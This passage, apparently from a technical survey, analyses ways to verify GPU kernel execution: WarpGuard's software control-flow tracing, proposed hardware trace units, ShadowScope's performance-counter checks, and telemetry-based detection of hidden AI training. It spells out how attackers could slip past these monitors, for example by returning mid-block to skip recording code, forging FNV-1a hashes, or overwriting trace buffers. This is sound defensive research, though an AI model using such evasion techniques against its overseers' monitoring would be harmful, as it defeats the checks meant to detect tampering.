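There may be very few correct hashes, as in the absolute-value kernel. Its 3,907 blocks contain 192 more threads than there are numbers, so six of the 31,256 warps have nothing to do and exit early. If the compiler has removed the branch on the sign, the other 31,250 all take the same path, and the verifier needs only two reference hashes. Per-warp hashes can still vary when a path depends on timing, for example if warps wait in a polling loop or take their next piece of work from a shared queue. The hash would have to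 ignore the jumps that depend on timing.

Lindenmeier and colleagues decided against hashing for three reasons. The SMs have to compute the hashes, which slowed the program enough to affect its real-time response. A single hash also doesn't show where a run went wrong or let the verifier check a long kernel while it is still running. And nobody can list the valid hashes for arbitrary inputs in advance.

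Dedicated hardware could remove the load on the SMs, and Lindenmeier and colleagues propose a hash engine for future GPUs. At one bit per branch, each SM would have to hash only about 21 MB/s. A separate hash for each warp would narrow a fault down to one warp, and the GPU could report intermediate hashes during a long kernel, for example after every million branches. The verifier would still need a fuller trace of the same run to identify the wrong jump.

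The lack of reference hashes is harder to fix. It matters little for a regular kernel, where the verifier can calculate the correct path from the input size. But Zhao and colleagues found branches in RSA encryption that depend on the secret key, so each key can produce a different hash. The verifier would have to rerun the kernel on the same input to find the correct hash. It could then often compare the two outputs directly, which would also reveal errors that leave the path unchanged.

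### Bandwidth, storage or decoding

Bandwidth is the first limit on the 16-byte records. PCIe can carry four billion of them per second, or 18% of the estimated branches, even if the link carries nothing else. A compact hardware trace fits easily within PCIe bandwidth on average, but short bursts can be much heavier. In a loop of four instructions, one of which is a branch, an H100 that used every issue slot would execute 224 billion branches per second, ten times the estimate. With warp tags, that trace would need about three times the PCIe bandwidth. Intel's Processor Trace already loses data on CPUs when the trace exceeds the available bandwidth, according to the perf wiki's *perf tools support for Intel Processor Trace*. A GPU trace unit would also have to drop data, or else pause the warps.

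The storage needed depends on how quickly the verifier checks the trace. At 2.8 GB/s, one GPU produces 10 TB of trace an hour, which an operator could keep on a few large drives and delete after checking. If the verifier checks the trace more slowly than the GPU produces it, the backlog keeps growing.

Decoding is therefore the tightest limit on a full hardware trace. According to *perf-intel-pt(1)*, decoding can take 100 to 1,000 times as long as recording. If one CPU core recorded 300 MB/s, its decoder would process 0.3 to 3 MB/s, and a single H100 would need roughly 900 to 9,000 such decoders. These figures are pessimistic because the Linux tool reconstructs the full flow of execution for a programmer to inspect. The more specialised checker by Ge and colleagues mostly kept up on spare CPU cores. In tests by Lindenmeier and colleagues, the two models with the most records overwhelmed both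 the verifier and the thread that forwarded the trace, but both ran on the same eight-core embedded board as the workload.

The verifier can avoid most of the decoding for regular kernels by generating the expected bits and comparing them with the trace, or by comparing hashes. Neither method works for irregular kernels, whose traces are also the largest and hardest to compress.

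## Lindenmeier's WarpGuard, control-flow attestation by software tracing

Lindenmeier and colleagues built WarpGuard to record and check the paths of kernels on NVIDIA GPUs in software. It traces the CPU program and its GPU kernels together, because an attacker can strike on either side or at the handover between them. They distinguish five classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker does | Record that should expose it |
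|---|---|---|
| A | diverts the CPU program | path of the CPU program |
| B | diverts a GPU kernel | path of each warp |
| C | changes a kernel's code before it reaches the GPU | hash of the kernel |
| D | launches a different approved kernel | hash of the kernel and place of the launch |
| E | changes the number of blocks or threads | launch configuration |

Earlier control-flow attestation systems covered only class A. Class B includes the kind of code reuse that Guo and colleagues demonstrated, but not the code injection they also demonstrated, which Lindenmeier and colleagues leave out of scope.

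### How WarpGuard records a run

Before deployment, the operator prepares a reference on a trusted machine, using a copy of the workload known to be good. The reference is a composite control-flow graph with three parts:

CFG_comp = (CFG_cpu, G, P)

CFG_cpu is the graph of the CPU program. G is a set of graphs, one for each kernel. P is a set of launch policies, one for each place in the CPU program that launches a kernel (a call site). Each policy contains the hash of the kernel that belongs there and the permitted numbers of blocks and threads. The policies join the CPU graph to the kernel graphs.

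Two existing tools add the recording code during the run. DynamoRIO rewrites CPU programs as they execute, and NVBit does the same for GPU kernels by recompiling their SASS (Villa, Stephenson and colleagues, *NVBit*, 2019). NVBit therefore needs no source code and works on closed libraries such as TensorRT. When the GPU first loads a function, an NVBit tool can inspect its instructions and insert calls to extra functions before or after any of them. Each inserted call has to save the kernel's state and restore it afterwards.

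A launch then goes as follows:

1. As the CPU program runs, the added code records each basic block and the CPU thread that executed it.
2. When a thread reaches a call that launches a kernel, the code also saves the position of that call.
3. The prover, which is part of the NVBit tool, intercepts the launch. It hashes the kernel, reads the launch configuration and fetches the saved call site.
4. The prover sends these values to the verifier as a launch record, together with a counter that increases with every launch.
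5. On the GPU, each warp writes a record whenever it enters a basic block.
6. The prover collects these records in batches, labels each batch with the launch counter and forwards it.

In a CUDA program, each kernel has a small CPU function, called a stub, that passes the launch to NVIDIA's runtime. On Arm processors, the stubs in some programs all go through the same piece of code, so a hook there would not show which part of the program started the launch. For step 2, WarpGuard therefore collects the stubs' addresses when the program registers its kernels and puts a hook before every jump to one of them.

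In step 5, all active threads of a warp execute the added code, but only the active thread with the lowest number writes a record. The others return immediately. The record has 16 bytes:

| Field | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Function index | 32 | which function of the kernel the warp is in |
| Block offset | 32 | distance in bytes from the start of that function to the basic block |
| SM number | 16 | which SM the warp is running on |
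| Warp number | 16 | which of the SM's warps it is |
| Active mask | 32 | which threads are taking part |

Each SM has its own ring buffer, a fixed region of memory that its warps fill to the end and then reuse from the start. A single shared buffer would force warps on different SMs to wait for each other. When a buffer is full, the warp that filled it sends its contents to the prover. After the kernel ends, a small extra kernel empties the buffers.

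### A diverging kernel, record by record

Take the kernel that computes absolute values, and suppose that its two arms are long enough for the compiler to keep the branch. It has four basic blocks:

```
A  (offset 000)  load x; if x < 0, jump to C
B  (offset 060)  handle a positive number; jump to D
C  (offset 0A0)  handle a negative number
D  (offset 0F0)  store the result; end
```

The graph permits four transfers: A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. The CPU program launches the kernel from offset 4A10 in its own code, with 3,907 blocks of 256 threads. The launch record contains the counter (say 17), the kernel's hash, the number of blocks, the number of threads per block, the CPU thread and the call site 4A10.

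One warp runs on SM 5 as warp 3. Its threads 0 to 19 hold positive numbers and threads 20 to 31 negative ones. It writes four records:

| Record | Function | Offset | SM | Warp | Active mask | Written by thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 000 | 5 | 3 | FFFFFFFF | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 060 | 5 | 3 | 000FFFFF | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0A0 | 5 | 3 | FFF00000 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0F0 | 5 | 3 | FFFFFFFF | 0 |

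The last column is only for explanation and takes up no space in the record.

The verifier first checks that the policy for call site 4A10 contains the same hash and numbers of blocks and threads as the launch. An unknown hash points to class C, a known hash at the wrong call site to class D, and a wrong configuration to class E.

If the launch is in order, the verifier uses the hash to find the kernel's graph and checks that all four offsets belong to blocks in it. It then checks the transfers. Record 2 has a partial mask, so the verifier starts a separate track for threads 0 to 19, and record 3 starts another for threads 20 to 31. Without separate tracks, it would look for a transfer from B to C, find none and raise a false alarm. Record 4 has the full mask again, so the two groups have reconverged. The verifier skips the edge check here because the last block that the whole warp entered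 together was A, and the graph has no edge from A to D.

### Slowdown on an embedded board

Lindenmeier and colleagues ran WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA board with eight Arm CPU cores, a GPU of the Ampere generation and 8 GB of memory that the CPU and GPU share. They compared recording every basic block with recording only the start of each function:

| Workload | Every block | Start of each function |
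|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, range | 2.4 to 128 times slower | 1.2 to 113 times slower |
| SPECaccel, mean | 39.3 times slower | 26.7 times slower |
| Eight TensorRT models | 15.5 to 120 times slower | 1.9 to 6.9 times slower |

SPECaccel is a suite of scientific programs written for servers. The researchers used its smallest workloads, and three of the programs did not fit in the board's memory.

To find the source of the overhead, they also ran versions of WarpGuard that inserted empty functions instead of recording code. These were almost as slow, so most of the overhead came from DynamoRIO and NVBit. Each tool alone slowed small test programs by up to about five times. NVBit was also the main source of overhead in Santos-Grueiro's system.

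According to IIT Kanpur's lecture notes on NVBit, the tool's overhead includes the time to compile the modified kernel and the time to execute the added code. Both appear in the SPECaccel results. The program `spF` normally finishes in 0.56 seconds, but NVBit needed 63.7 seconds just to modify its kernels. `ilbdc` launches a single kernel 1,000 times and normally takes 17.8 seconds. NVBit spent only 0.7 seconds modifying that kernel, and the whole run was 2.4 times slower. `md` has three long-running kernels, and its slowdown came from executing the added code. That slowdown fell from 9.3 times to 1.3 times when WarpGuard recorded only the start of each function.

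When WarpGuard recorded every block, the image classifier ResNet-50 slowed down the least of the AI models and processed 20.5 images per second. MobileNet, an object detector, slowed down more but processed 34.9 images per second. YOLOv3-Tiny, another object detector, processed 0.22, or one image every four and a half seconds. Lindenmeier and colleagues consider the speeds with function-level recording suitable for embedded devices, but function-level records can miss a jump into the middle of a function.

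These slowdowns may be acceptable on a robot with computing power to spare. In a data centre, a slowdown of 15.5 times means an operator needs more than 15 GPUs to do the work of one. The slowdown does make the trace easier to transport. The estimate for 16-byte records on an H100 was 360 GB/s at full speed, and a GPU running 15.5 times slower would produce about 23 GB/s, which fits within PCIe bandwidth. But the verifier still has to check the same total number of records.

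NVIDIA describes NVBit as a research prototype without guaranteed support. Since version 1.7.5 it has serialised all kernel launches, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, so CPU threads can no longer launch kernels at the same time. It also cannot run together with NVIDIA's Nsight profiling tools, which use the same mechanism to enter a program. eunomia-bpf's *NVBit Tutorial*, an unofficial guide, puts the typical slowdown at two to five times for a tool that counts instructions by basic block and at 100 to 1,000 times for tools that record every memory access. WarpGuard's slowdowns of 2.4 to 128 times with every block recorded fall within this range.

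### The reproduced hijack

To test detection, Lindenmeier and colleagues adapted attack code published by Guo and colleagues. A kernel named `k1` calls a helper function, `sum1`, which adds 1 to each entry of a buffer. `sum1` also writes to an array on the stack, at a position that the attacker chooses. By choosing a position past the end of the array, the attacker overwrites the saved return address. `sum1` then returns into `sum2`, a function that never executes in a normal run and that adds 10 instead of 1.

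In the normal run, all records passed. In the attack, the offsets inside `sum2` passed the check for known blocks because `sum2` is part of the kernel's graph. But the edge check failed as soon as the warp went from the return in `sum1` to the start of `sum2`, since no correct run can make that transfer.

`sum2` was in the graph only because the researchers had added a call to it in `k1` that never executes. WarpGuard instruments only a kernel and the functions it can reach through calls. Without the dead call, `sum2` would have contained no recording code, and whatever the attacker ran there would have left no records. The verifier might still have noticed the attack if `sum2` had returned to the wrong place in instrumented code. In the attack on the image-recognition service, the attacker took the fragments from library code that NVIDIA loads with every CUDA program. A kernel has no reason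 to call most of that code, so WarpGuard would probably leave it uninstrumented. To cover such attacks, WarpGuard would have to instrument all loaded code.

WarpGuard can miss attacks even in instrumented functions, because the recording code runs only at the start of a basic block. An attacker can skip it by returning to an instruction later in the block, and many of the fragments used for code reuse begin there and end in a return. A chain of such fragments that ends by returning to the correct place could leave the same records as a normal run. A hardware trace unit would catch the chain, because it records the destination of every uncompressed return.

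This hijack is the only attack that Lindenmeier and colleagues tested. For classes C, D and E, they argue from the design. The prototype records the launches and prints a summary at the end, which a person must compare with the policies. It also collects the CPU trace without checking it, so coverage of class A relies on earlier systems.

### What the edge check lets through

In the example, the verifier skipped the edge check when the warp reconverged at D, so it would have accepted any other block of the kernel in record 4. An attacker who diverts a whole warp just after its groups rejoin could therefore pass verification. The verifier could close this gap by requiring the warp to reappear at the meeting point, which an instruction in the machine code, BSSY, declares before the warp splits.

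The same information would help with nested branches. Suppose threads 0 to 19 split again inside their own arm and rejoin before D. Their mask returns to 000FFFFF rather than the full mask, so a verifier that followed the stated rule literally would not detect the reconvergence and would report a missing edge in an honest run.

WarpGuard has a more serious weakness at the start of a new group. Lindenmeier and colleagues require an edge between two consecutive records unless the later one is the first of a diverged group. If a false return address diverts only thread 7, that thread continues with the mask 00000080. It then looks like a new group, so its first record needs no valid edge leading to it. The researchers write that the verifier tracks each group independently, but they don't say whether it compares a group's first block with the place where the warp split. They report no test with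 a single diverted thread. Santos-Grueiro tested one, and the system in that study, which checks each thread separately, stopped it.

When a block ends in an indirect branch, or in either of two kinds of call with an absolute address, the verifier accepts any known block as the next one. It lists these cases at the end of the run. The researchers found no indirect branches in their test programs, but the code that Santos-Grueiro collected contains some. An attacker who can corrupt a jump table would look for these branches.

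WarpGuard also checks returns too loosely. Its graph lets a function return to any place that calls it, and it pools the return sites of all absolute calls. The full check by Ge and colleagues matched each return with its own call. WarpGuard's verifier receives each warp's blocks in order, so it could do the same, but it compares only neighbouring records. It therefore also accepts any number of loop iterations. In the matrix–vector kernel, a run that stopped after three of four multiplications would pass, although the records contain enough information to detect it.

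### Warp numbers that can change

All these checks depend on the verifier grouping each warp's records, which it does by SM number and warp number. Lindenmeier and colleagues state that a warp stays on the same SM for the whole launch, and they rely on this to keep its records in order.

NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA v7.5*, the manual for PTX, gives no such guarantee and describes both numbers as volatile. They show where a thread is at the moment of reading and may change during execution, for instance when the GPU interrupts a thread and later reschedules it. A reply in *preemption of GPU threads*, an older discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, says they can change when a kernel launches other kernels or when an NVIDIA debugger runs in a particular mode. An ordinary inference run may involve neither. If a warp moves, the verifier receives one path that breaks off and another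 that begins in the middle of the kernel, which could cause a false alarm or mix up the histories of two warps.

Even a warp that stays in place has no unique identifier. According to the manual, the warp number is unique within a block of threads but not across the blocks of a launch. The GPU also has to reuse the numbers. An H100 holds at most 8,448 warps at a time, and the absolute-value kernel has 31,256, so on average almost four warps would use each number in turn. The records don't mark the change from one warp to the next, so a hijacked warp that jumped back to the kernel's first block of code could look like a new warp starting in the same slot.

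NVIDIA recommends that kernels calculate a warp's identity from the block and thread indices, which do not change. WarpGuard could do this without making its records longer. The 32 bits that now hold the SM and warp numbers can distinguish 4.3 billion warps, enough for all but enormous launches.

### What the launch record proves

If an attacker swapped a program's kernel for encrypting data with its kernel for copying it, the launch record and a policy for each call site would reveal the swap, but a list of approved kernels would not, because both kernels would be on it.

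How much this proves depends on what the hash covers. Lindenmeier and colleagues write that it "covers all instruction bytes, not just branch targets", but they describe both the design and the prototype as hashing only each instruction's offset and opcode. The opcode determines the operation, such as an addition. The hash omits the operands, which supply the registers, constants and addresses. SASS instructions have been 16 bytes long since Volta, and most have between one and four operands, according to PNF Software's *Reversing Nvidia GPU’s SASS code*. An attacker who changed the constant in `sum1` from 1 to 10 would achieve the same result as the reproduced hijack without changing the execution path or the hash.

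The destination of a direct branch is also an operand, so the hash stays the same if an attacker redirects an ordinary branch in the kernel's code, but the edge check should detect the change. Neither check would detect a redirect of one of the absolute calls after which the verifier accepts any block.

The hash function, FNV-1a, adds a further weakness. It is a fast function for purposes such as looking up entries in a table, and it processes one byte b at a time:

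h ← (h ⊕ b) × p mod 2⁶⁴

h is the running hash, ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit, and p is a fixed prime. The hash has no key and every step can be undone, so an attacker can calculate forwards from the start and backwards from the desired hash until two values match in the middle. This takes roughly 2³² (four billion) attempts in each direction, which is feasible on an ordinary server if the kernel has room for harmless filler instructions. The attacker could then change opcodes too.

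Both weaknesses are easy to repair. Version 1.8 of NVBit, released in April 2026, can give a tool each instruction's complete binary form, and the prover could pass these bytes to a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. The prover would also have to hash each kernel more than once. It currently keeps a kernel's hash after the first launch to save time, so it would not detect if someone later overwrote the code in GPU memory.

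The configuration in the launch record consists of the numbers of blocks and threads. It does not include the kernel's arguments, which give the locations of the weights and inputs and set how long the loops run, so an attacker could launch the right kernel from the right call site with the wrong weights. The block and thread counts can also vary in legitimate runs. An input of two million numbers needs 7,813 blocks, instead of the 3,907 needed for one million, so a policy for a service with inputs of different sizes has to allow a range or calculate the right count from the input size. If it allows a range, an attacker could launch fewer blocks than the input needs and skip part of the work.

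### Who could change the records

WarpGuard depends on the operating system, the GPU driver and the prover being honest, so its records prove very little if the host is hostile. A user normally activates an NVBit tool by setting an environment variable before the program starts. A dishonest operator could run a second program without that setting, and WarpGuard would not record that program's kernels.

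An outsider who hijacks a kernel on an honest host can also attack the records, because NVBit's buffers are in memory that every kernel of the same program can write to. The recording code writes an entry when the warp enters a block, but the attacker may be able to change that entry before the prover reads it.

Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and call their protection probabilistic. The attacker has to find the buffer in a very large range of addresses, and the user can make the buffers smaller so that the prover empties them more often, though this adds overhead. The buffer's address is random, but an attacker who can read the kernel's code may be able to look it up there, because NVBit writes a pointer to the buffer into the modified kernel wherever it inserts a call.

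The prover is exposed on the CPU side as well, because it runs inside the process it attests. An attacker who took over that process could send false launch records over the prover's connection. This is a class A attack, one of the kinds WarpGuard is meant to expose. Roh and colleagues reached the CPU process from a kernel, so a class B attack could have the same result. The WarpGuard researchers suggest moving the prover to a separate process to make it faster. The move would also improve security if the separate process had its own protected memory.

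### Kernels compiled at run time

The verifier looks up a kernel's graph by the kernel's hash, and the operator obtains both the graph and the hash from an offline pass over the application. A kernel that PyTorch generates during the run has no entry from that pass, and WarpGuard treats an unknown hash as a class C attack. The operator would have to either accept a false alarm for every new kernel or let unknown kernels run unchecked.

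Such kernels can also come from sources other than PyTorch. NVIDIA describes PTX as a virtual instruction set that gives programs forward compatibility and that other programming languages can target. If a program contains a kernel only as PTX, the driver compiles it to SASS on the machine where it runs. A new driver version or a different GPU can therefore change the machine code, the hash and perhaps the graph, even if the program stays the same.

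The prover could extract a graph from each new kernel just before its first launch, when NVBit already disassembles it. Such a graph would expose a later hijack, because the permitted paths are fixed once the code exists. It could not show that the original code was right. If an attacker had tampered with the compiler or its input, the graph would describe the attacker's kernel and every record would match it.

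To rule that out, the verifier could repeat the compilation, if the compiler always gives the same result. An operator could instead compile all the kernels in advance and forbid new ones, but this loses some of the speed and flexibility people use these compilers for. Lindenmeier and colleagues expect difficulties with precision, security coverage and performance. Performance is already a problem in `spF`, where modifying the kernels took more than a hundred times as long as the program itself.

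### The two hardware proposals

Most of the overhead comes from the software tools, so Lindenmeier and colleagues propose replacing them. The CPU side could use Intel's Processor Trace or Arm's CoreSight, and they suggest two possible additions for the GPU side.

One is a cryptographic hash engine inside the GPU, which would send the verifier only a hash of the path.

The other is hardware that records the addresses a kernel visits and writes them directly into CPU memory belonging to the prover's root of trust, the part of the system the verifier already relies on. A hijacked kernel could then no longer edit its own trace, and the GPU could run the original code instead of a modified copy. If the hardware recorded every control transfer, the trace would also show attacks that start in the middle of a block or in an uninstrumented library. On a data-centre GPU, the hardware would need a more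 compact format than WarpGuard's 16-byte records to stay within PCIe bandwidth.

With direct tracing, the host would still choose which memory to use. That is acceptable in Lindenmeier's threat model because the operating system is trusted. A customer who distrusts the host would also need the GPU to encrypt and sign the trace before it left the chip, and to refuse to run work if someone had turned tracing off.

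The researchers also recommend that GPUs enforce the CPU rule that no memory page can be both writable and executable. This would stop the code injection that WarpGuard does not cover.

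## ShadowScope and performance counters as partial evidence

Performance counters record far less than WarpGuard does because they only count events such as executed instructions. These totals don't show which path a kernel took through its code, but a hijacked kernel often executes more or fewer instructions than it normally would, or reads a different amount of memory. ShadowScope, a research system from Binghamton University and the University of California, Riverside, checks for these differences. Other researchers use counters, power or temperature to work out what kind of job a GPU is running.

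### What NVIDIA's profiling tools can observe

NVIDIA says CUPTI, the library behind its profiling tools, can count instructions, memory accesses, cache hits, branches and divergent branches. In the matrix–vector loop with n = 4, each warp executes 14 lines of the listing. A run that stops after three multiplications executes only 11, so the instruction count alone would reveal the early stop, which WarpGuard's edge check would miss. Like a branch trace, the count would not reveal wrong weights or an addition in place of the multiplication, although a counter for one type of instruction might reveal the addition.

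CUPTI can also sample the program counter. At intervals, the hardware records which instruction a warp has reached and, if the warp is waiting, why. A sample inside a function that the kernel should never enter would be strong evidence of a hijack. But the samples don't show the warp's full path through the code, and they can miss brief events. If the attacker's code takes 0.01% of the running time, 10,000 independent samples have a 63% chance of hitting it at least once.

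Starting with the Blackwell generation, the GPU's hardware event system can record when each kernel starts and ends. NVIDIA says these timestamps are more accurate than those from its older method, which relies on added software. A verifier could compare each kernel's duration with its duration in trusted runs, and look for busy periods that don't match any declared launch. But different code can take the same amount of time, so a dishonest program could skip part of its work and fill the time with something else.

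CUPTI passes all these readings to software on the host, so a hostile host could change them.

### Why ordinary users cannot read the counters

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that one program can use performance counters to spy on another that shares its GPU. The spy can read only the counters for its own kernels, but both programs use the same caches. When the victim loads data, it can push the spy's data out of a cache, which raises the spy's count of cache misses. The spy ran at least one block on every SM and made its warps use different parts of the hardware, so that it competed with the victim for each part.

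UC Riverside (2018) reports that a machine-learning classifier could recover the structure of the victim's neural network, including the number of neurons in a layer, from the spy's counters. Another attack in the paper tracked free GPU memory, without needing the counters, and identified which of 200 popular websites a user had opened with about 90% accuracy.

NVIDIA responded by restricting access. Its help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, named after the error users now see, cites the paper as the reason. Since driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, only administrators can read the counters unless the operator changes a setting. The restriction also covers the hardware event system. NIST's record of the vulnerability, *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, notes that an attacker needs local access to the machine.

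Driver version R610 introduced separate permissions for profiling a program's own work, profiling the whole GPU, and collecting hardware traces. An honest operator can therefore let a monitoring account read the counters without giving it full control of the machine. The permissions don't limit a hostile host, because the administrator always has access. In confidential mode, the GPU disables the counters for everyone.

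The side channel also matters to a verifier, because if a victim's kernel can change a spy's counters, a harmless neighbouring kernel can change the counters of the kernel being verified. Divergence also hides branch decisions from a spy, as Naghibijouybari and colleagues point out, and a verifier that relies on the counters can't see them either.

### How ShadowScope checks a kernel

Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, assume an honest host. Their attacker is a remote user who exploits a memory bug in a kernel, or someone who runs a harmful kernel on the same GPU. They trust the counters and assume that the attacker cannot change the readings. The system works as follows:

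1. During trusted runs, ShadowScope reads the counters repeatedly while each kernel runs. These readings become the kernel's reference trace.
2. The programmer adds a small marker kernel before and after each kernel. The marker performs atomic compare-and-swap operations, which change a value in memory only if it still equals an expected value. Ordinary kernels rarely use them, so their counter jumps at each boundary.
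3. In a monitored run, a CPU thread reads four counters over and over: executed instructions, memory loads, memory stores and compare-and-swap operations. On a V100 with 80 SMs, each reading yields 320 values.
4. ShadowScope cuts the trace at the markers and compares each segment with the reference for that kernel.
5. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference exceeds 0.8. After four successive mismatches, ShadowScope flags the kernel as compromised.

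The markers can also encode the input size and grid dimensions, so ShadowScope picks the right reference. Checking each kernel separately prevents a delay in one from distorting the comparison for the rest of the program.

The correlation tells ShadowScope whether two traces rise and fall together. Almusaddar and colleagues give no formula, but the usual coefficient for a trace x and a reference y is

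r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. ShadowScope shifts one trace against the other in time to find the best match, because readings often arrive early or late.

This measure does not depend on the overall level of the counts. If the reference counts are 10, 20, 40, 20 and a new run's counts are 20, 40, 80, 40, then r is exactly 1, although the new run did twice the work. For a regular kernel, checking the final instruction total would be simpler and could catch more, such as the loop that stopped early.

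ShadowScope raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row, so a single wrong reading does not trigger one. But if each mismatch refers to a whole kernel run, an attacker who hijacks a single launch would go unnoticed, and the attack on the image-recognition service needed only one malicious request.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Almusaddar and colleagues tested ShadowScope against four attacks. The buffer overflow redirects a kernel to other code. The layer-skipping attack prevents part of a neural network from running. Rowhammer reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows may flip. The slowdown attack makes the memory chips refresh themselves so often that other programs have to wait. To detect the two memory attacks, ShadowScope counted memory reads and cache requests instead of instructions.

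For each program, the researchers recorded 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 traces under attack:

| Attack | GPU | Programs | Attacks detected | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% (`sortingNetworks`) |
| Skipped layers | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 4% (CifarNet and ResNet-50) |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% (`huffman`) |
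| Slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% (`huffman`) |

The detection and false-alarm columns give averages over the programs. The lowest detection rate was 87%, also for `sortingNetworks`.

Performance counters can reveal layer skipping that a launch record misses. If an attacker overwrites a kernel in GPU memory so that it does nothing, the CPU still launches it and the launch record looks normal, but the instruction count between the two markers drops to almost zero. In the test on CifarNet, whose trace normally shows eight kernels, the second kernel was missing.

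The kernels in `sortingNetworks` finish so quickly that the profiler took fewer than 20 readings of each. The researchers also saw more false alarms in `huffman` when there were fewer than 50 readings per kernel. A correlation based on so few points varies a lot by chance. If an honest run and its reference have a true correlation of 0.9, the measured value falls below 0.8 in about 0.5% of comparisons with 50 readings, 6% with 20 and 16% with 10, by a standard approximation that treats the readings as independent. On a faster GPU, the same kernel finishes sooner and yields fewer readings, so the measured correlation varies more.

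Other kernels running at the same time also distort the trace. Almusaddar and colleagues measured this with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one trace to fit another and scores a perfect match as 1. The neural network AlexNet scored 0.982 when it ran alone. The score fell to 0.953 with up to three more copies of AlexNet running, and to 0.897 when AlexNet ran alongside a program that adds vectors. The researchers acknowledge that this could cause more false alarms, but they did not measure how many. These scores are not comparable to the 0.8 threshold, which applies to a different measure.

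CUPTI can collect totals over a period in which several kernels run together, but these totals do not separate one kernel's events from another's.

### What a false-alarm rate means for a server

Suppose a server launches a million kernels a day and ShadowScope checks each launch separately, with the false-alarm rates from the tests. A rate of 2% would produce 20,000 false alarms a day, 4% would produce 40,000, and 9% would produce 90,000. If all the kernels were as short as those in `sortingNetworks`, there would be 250,000. If one launch were a real attack and ShadowScope flagged it, the operator would still have to find it among the false alarms.

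A million launches a day is also a modest number. AlexNet runs as ten kernels, so a server would reach a million launches in a day by processing slightly more than one image per second.

The assumption that each launch is judged separately affects the number of alarms, because the tests counted alarms per trace, and a trace of a neural network contains several kernels. If the 2% applied to a full run of ten kernels, a million launches would produce 2,000 alarms, which is still too many to investigate by hand.

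Some programs had no false alarms, but 100 normal traces are too few to show that the rate is low enough. With no alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that a server would have at most one false alarm a day would take about three million normal runs without an alarm.

ShadowScope's alarms could still be used to trigger a closer check. An operator could rerun a suspicious kernel with the same input and compare the results, or switch on WarpGuard for the next few requests. At a 4% false-alarm rate, the server would have to repeat one launch in 25.

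### ShadowScope+, a proposed hardware version

Almusaddar and colleagues designed ShadowScope+ to take readings more often and without the CPU, though it would need new hardware. Each SM has its own set of eight counters and sends their values at the end of every sampling window to a validator, a small circuit on the same chip. The validator waits for the values from all the SMs running the kernel, adds them up and compares the totals with the reference. If the difference is too large, the validator signals the GPU to stop the kernel and alerts the CPU through the driver.

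Because the validator compares the totals themselves, it would notice a run that did twice the work in the same pattern over time. But summing the counts across all the SMs makes small changes hard to detect. In the absolute-value kernel, which has 31,256 warps, one hijacked warp that executed ten times its normal number of instructions would raise the total by about 0.03%. ShadowScope does not report a test in which an attacker diverted only one warp.

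The evaluation of ShadowScope+ used GPGPU-Sim, which simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, to model a GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010 with 15 SMs. Across six programs, ShadowScope+ slowed execution by 4.6% on average, ranging from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for CifarNet. The overhead is higher for memory-heavy programs because the readings compete with them for the chip's internal network. The additional circuits would take up about 0.03% of the chip's area.

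The security tests were small. For four programs, the researchers compared normal traces with traces under attack, and the similarity was always below 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also detected a missing layer in AlexNet and CifarNet. They report no false-alarm rate for the hardware version, so it is unclear how much false alarms would fall with more frequent readings.

The data rate on a current GPU could also be higher than the simulation suggests. Each SM sends 36 bytes per window, so with windows of 1,000 clock cycles, the 132 SMs of an H100 would send about 8 GB/s to the validator, almost three times the estimate for a trace with one bit per branch. Longer windows would reduce the rate but bring back the problem of short kernels. The readings never leave the chip, so they would not use PCIe bandwidth.

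### Similar counts from different work

Even perfect counters would miss some attacks, because very different computations can produce the same totals. An attacker who knows which counters the verifier reads could also try to keep their values close to the reference. The four attacks in the tests did not try this, so the detection rates do not show how ShadowScope would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

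Trusting the counters is also a strong assumption. CUPTI can only profile kernels in the same program as the profiler, so the readings are as exposed as WarpGuard's prover to an attacker who takes over that program. ShadowScope+ would avoid this, but it loads its references into ordinary GPU memory, where a hijacked kernel might be able to overwrite them. A hostile host operator could load false references or discard the alarm that the driver receives. An outside verifier would need the validator to sign both its results and the identity of the reference it used.

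The method also needs a reference for every kernel, input size and type of GPU, so kernels generated at run time are a problem here too. The researchers tested the software on a V100 from 2017 and on a consumer graphics card, so its performance on current data-centre GPUs is unknown.

### Recognising a type of workload

Some verifiers may not need to know whether each kernel ran correctly. For example, an international agreement might allow companies to run AI models but restrict training new ones. An inspector would then want to know whether a GPU is training a model.

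Detailed counters can help with this, but reading them is slow. sept-usc's *Wave* is a system for checking which model a GPU runs. Its code collects the counters with Nsight Compute and supports the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts *Wave*'s accuracy at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%.

Rahman and Tajdari instead used nine readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, that NVIDIA's management software provides once a second with no measurable slowdown. A single reading can be misleading. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) found that training and a Rowhammer attack both kept the SMs on an L40S 100% busy, but training drew 349 watts and the attack drew 237.

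The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads. It was right 98.2% of the time and labeled other workloads as training 3.06% of the time. If that rate applied to each 30-second window, a GPU that never trained a model would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

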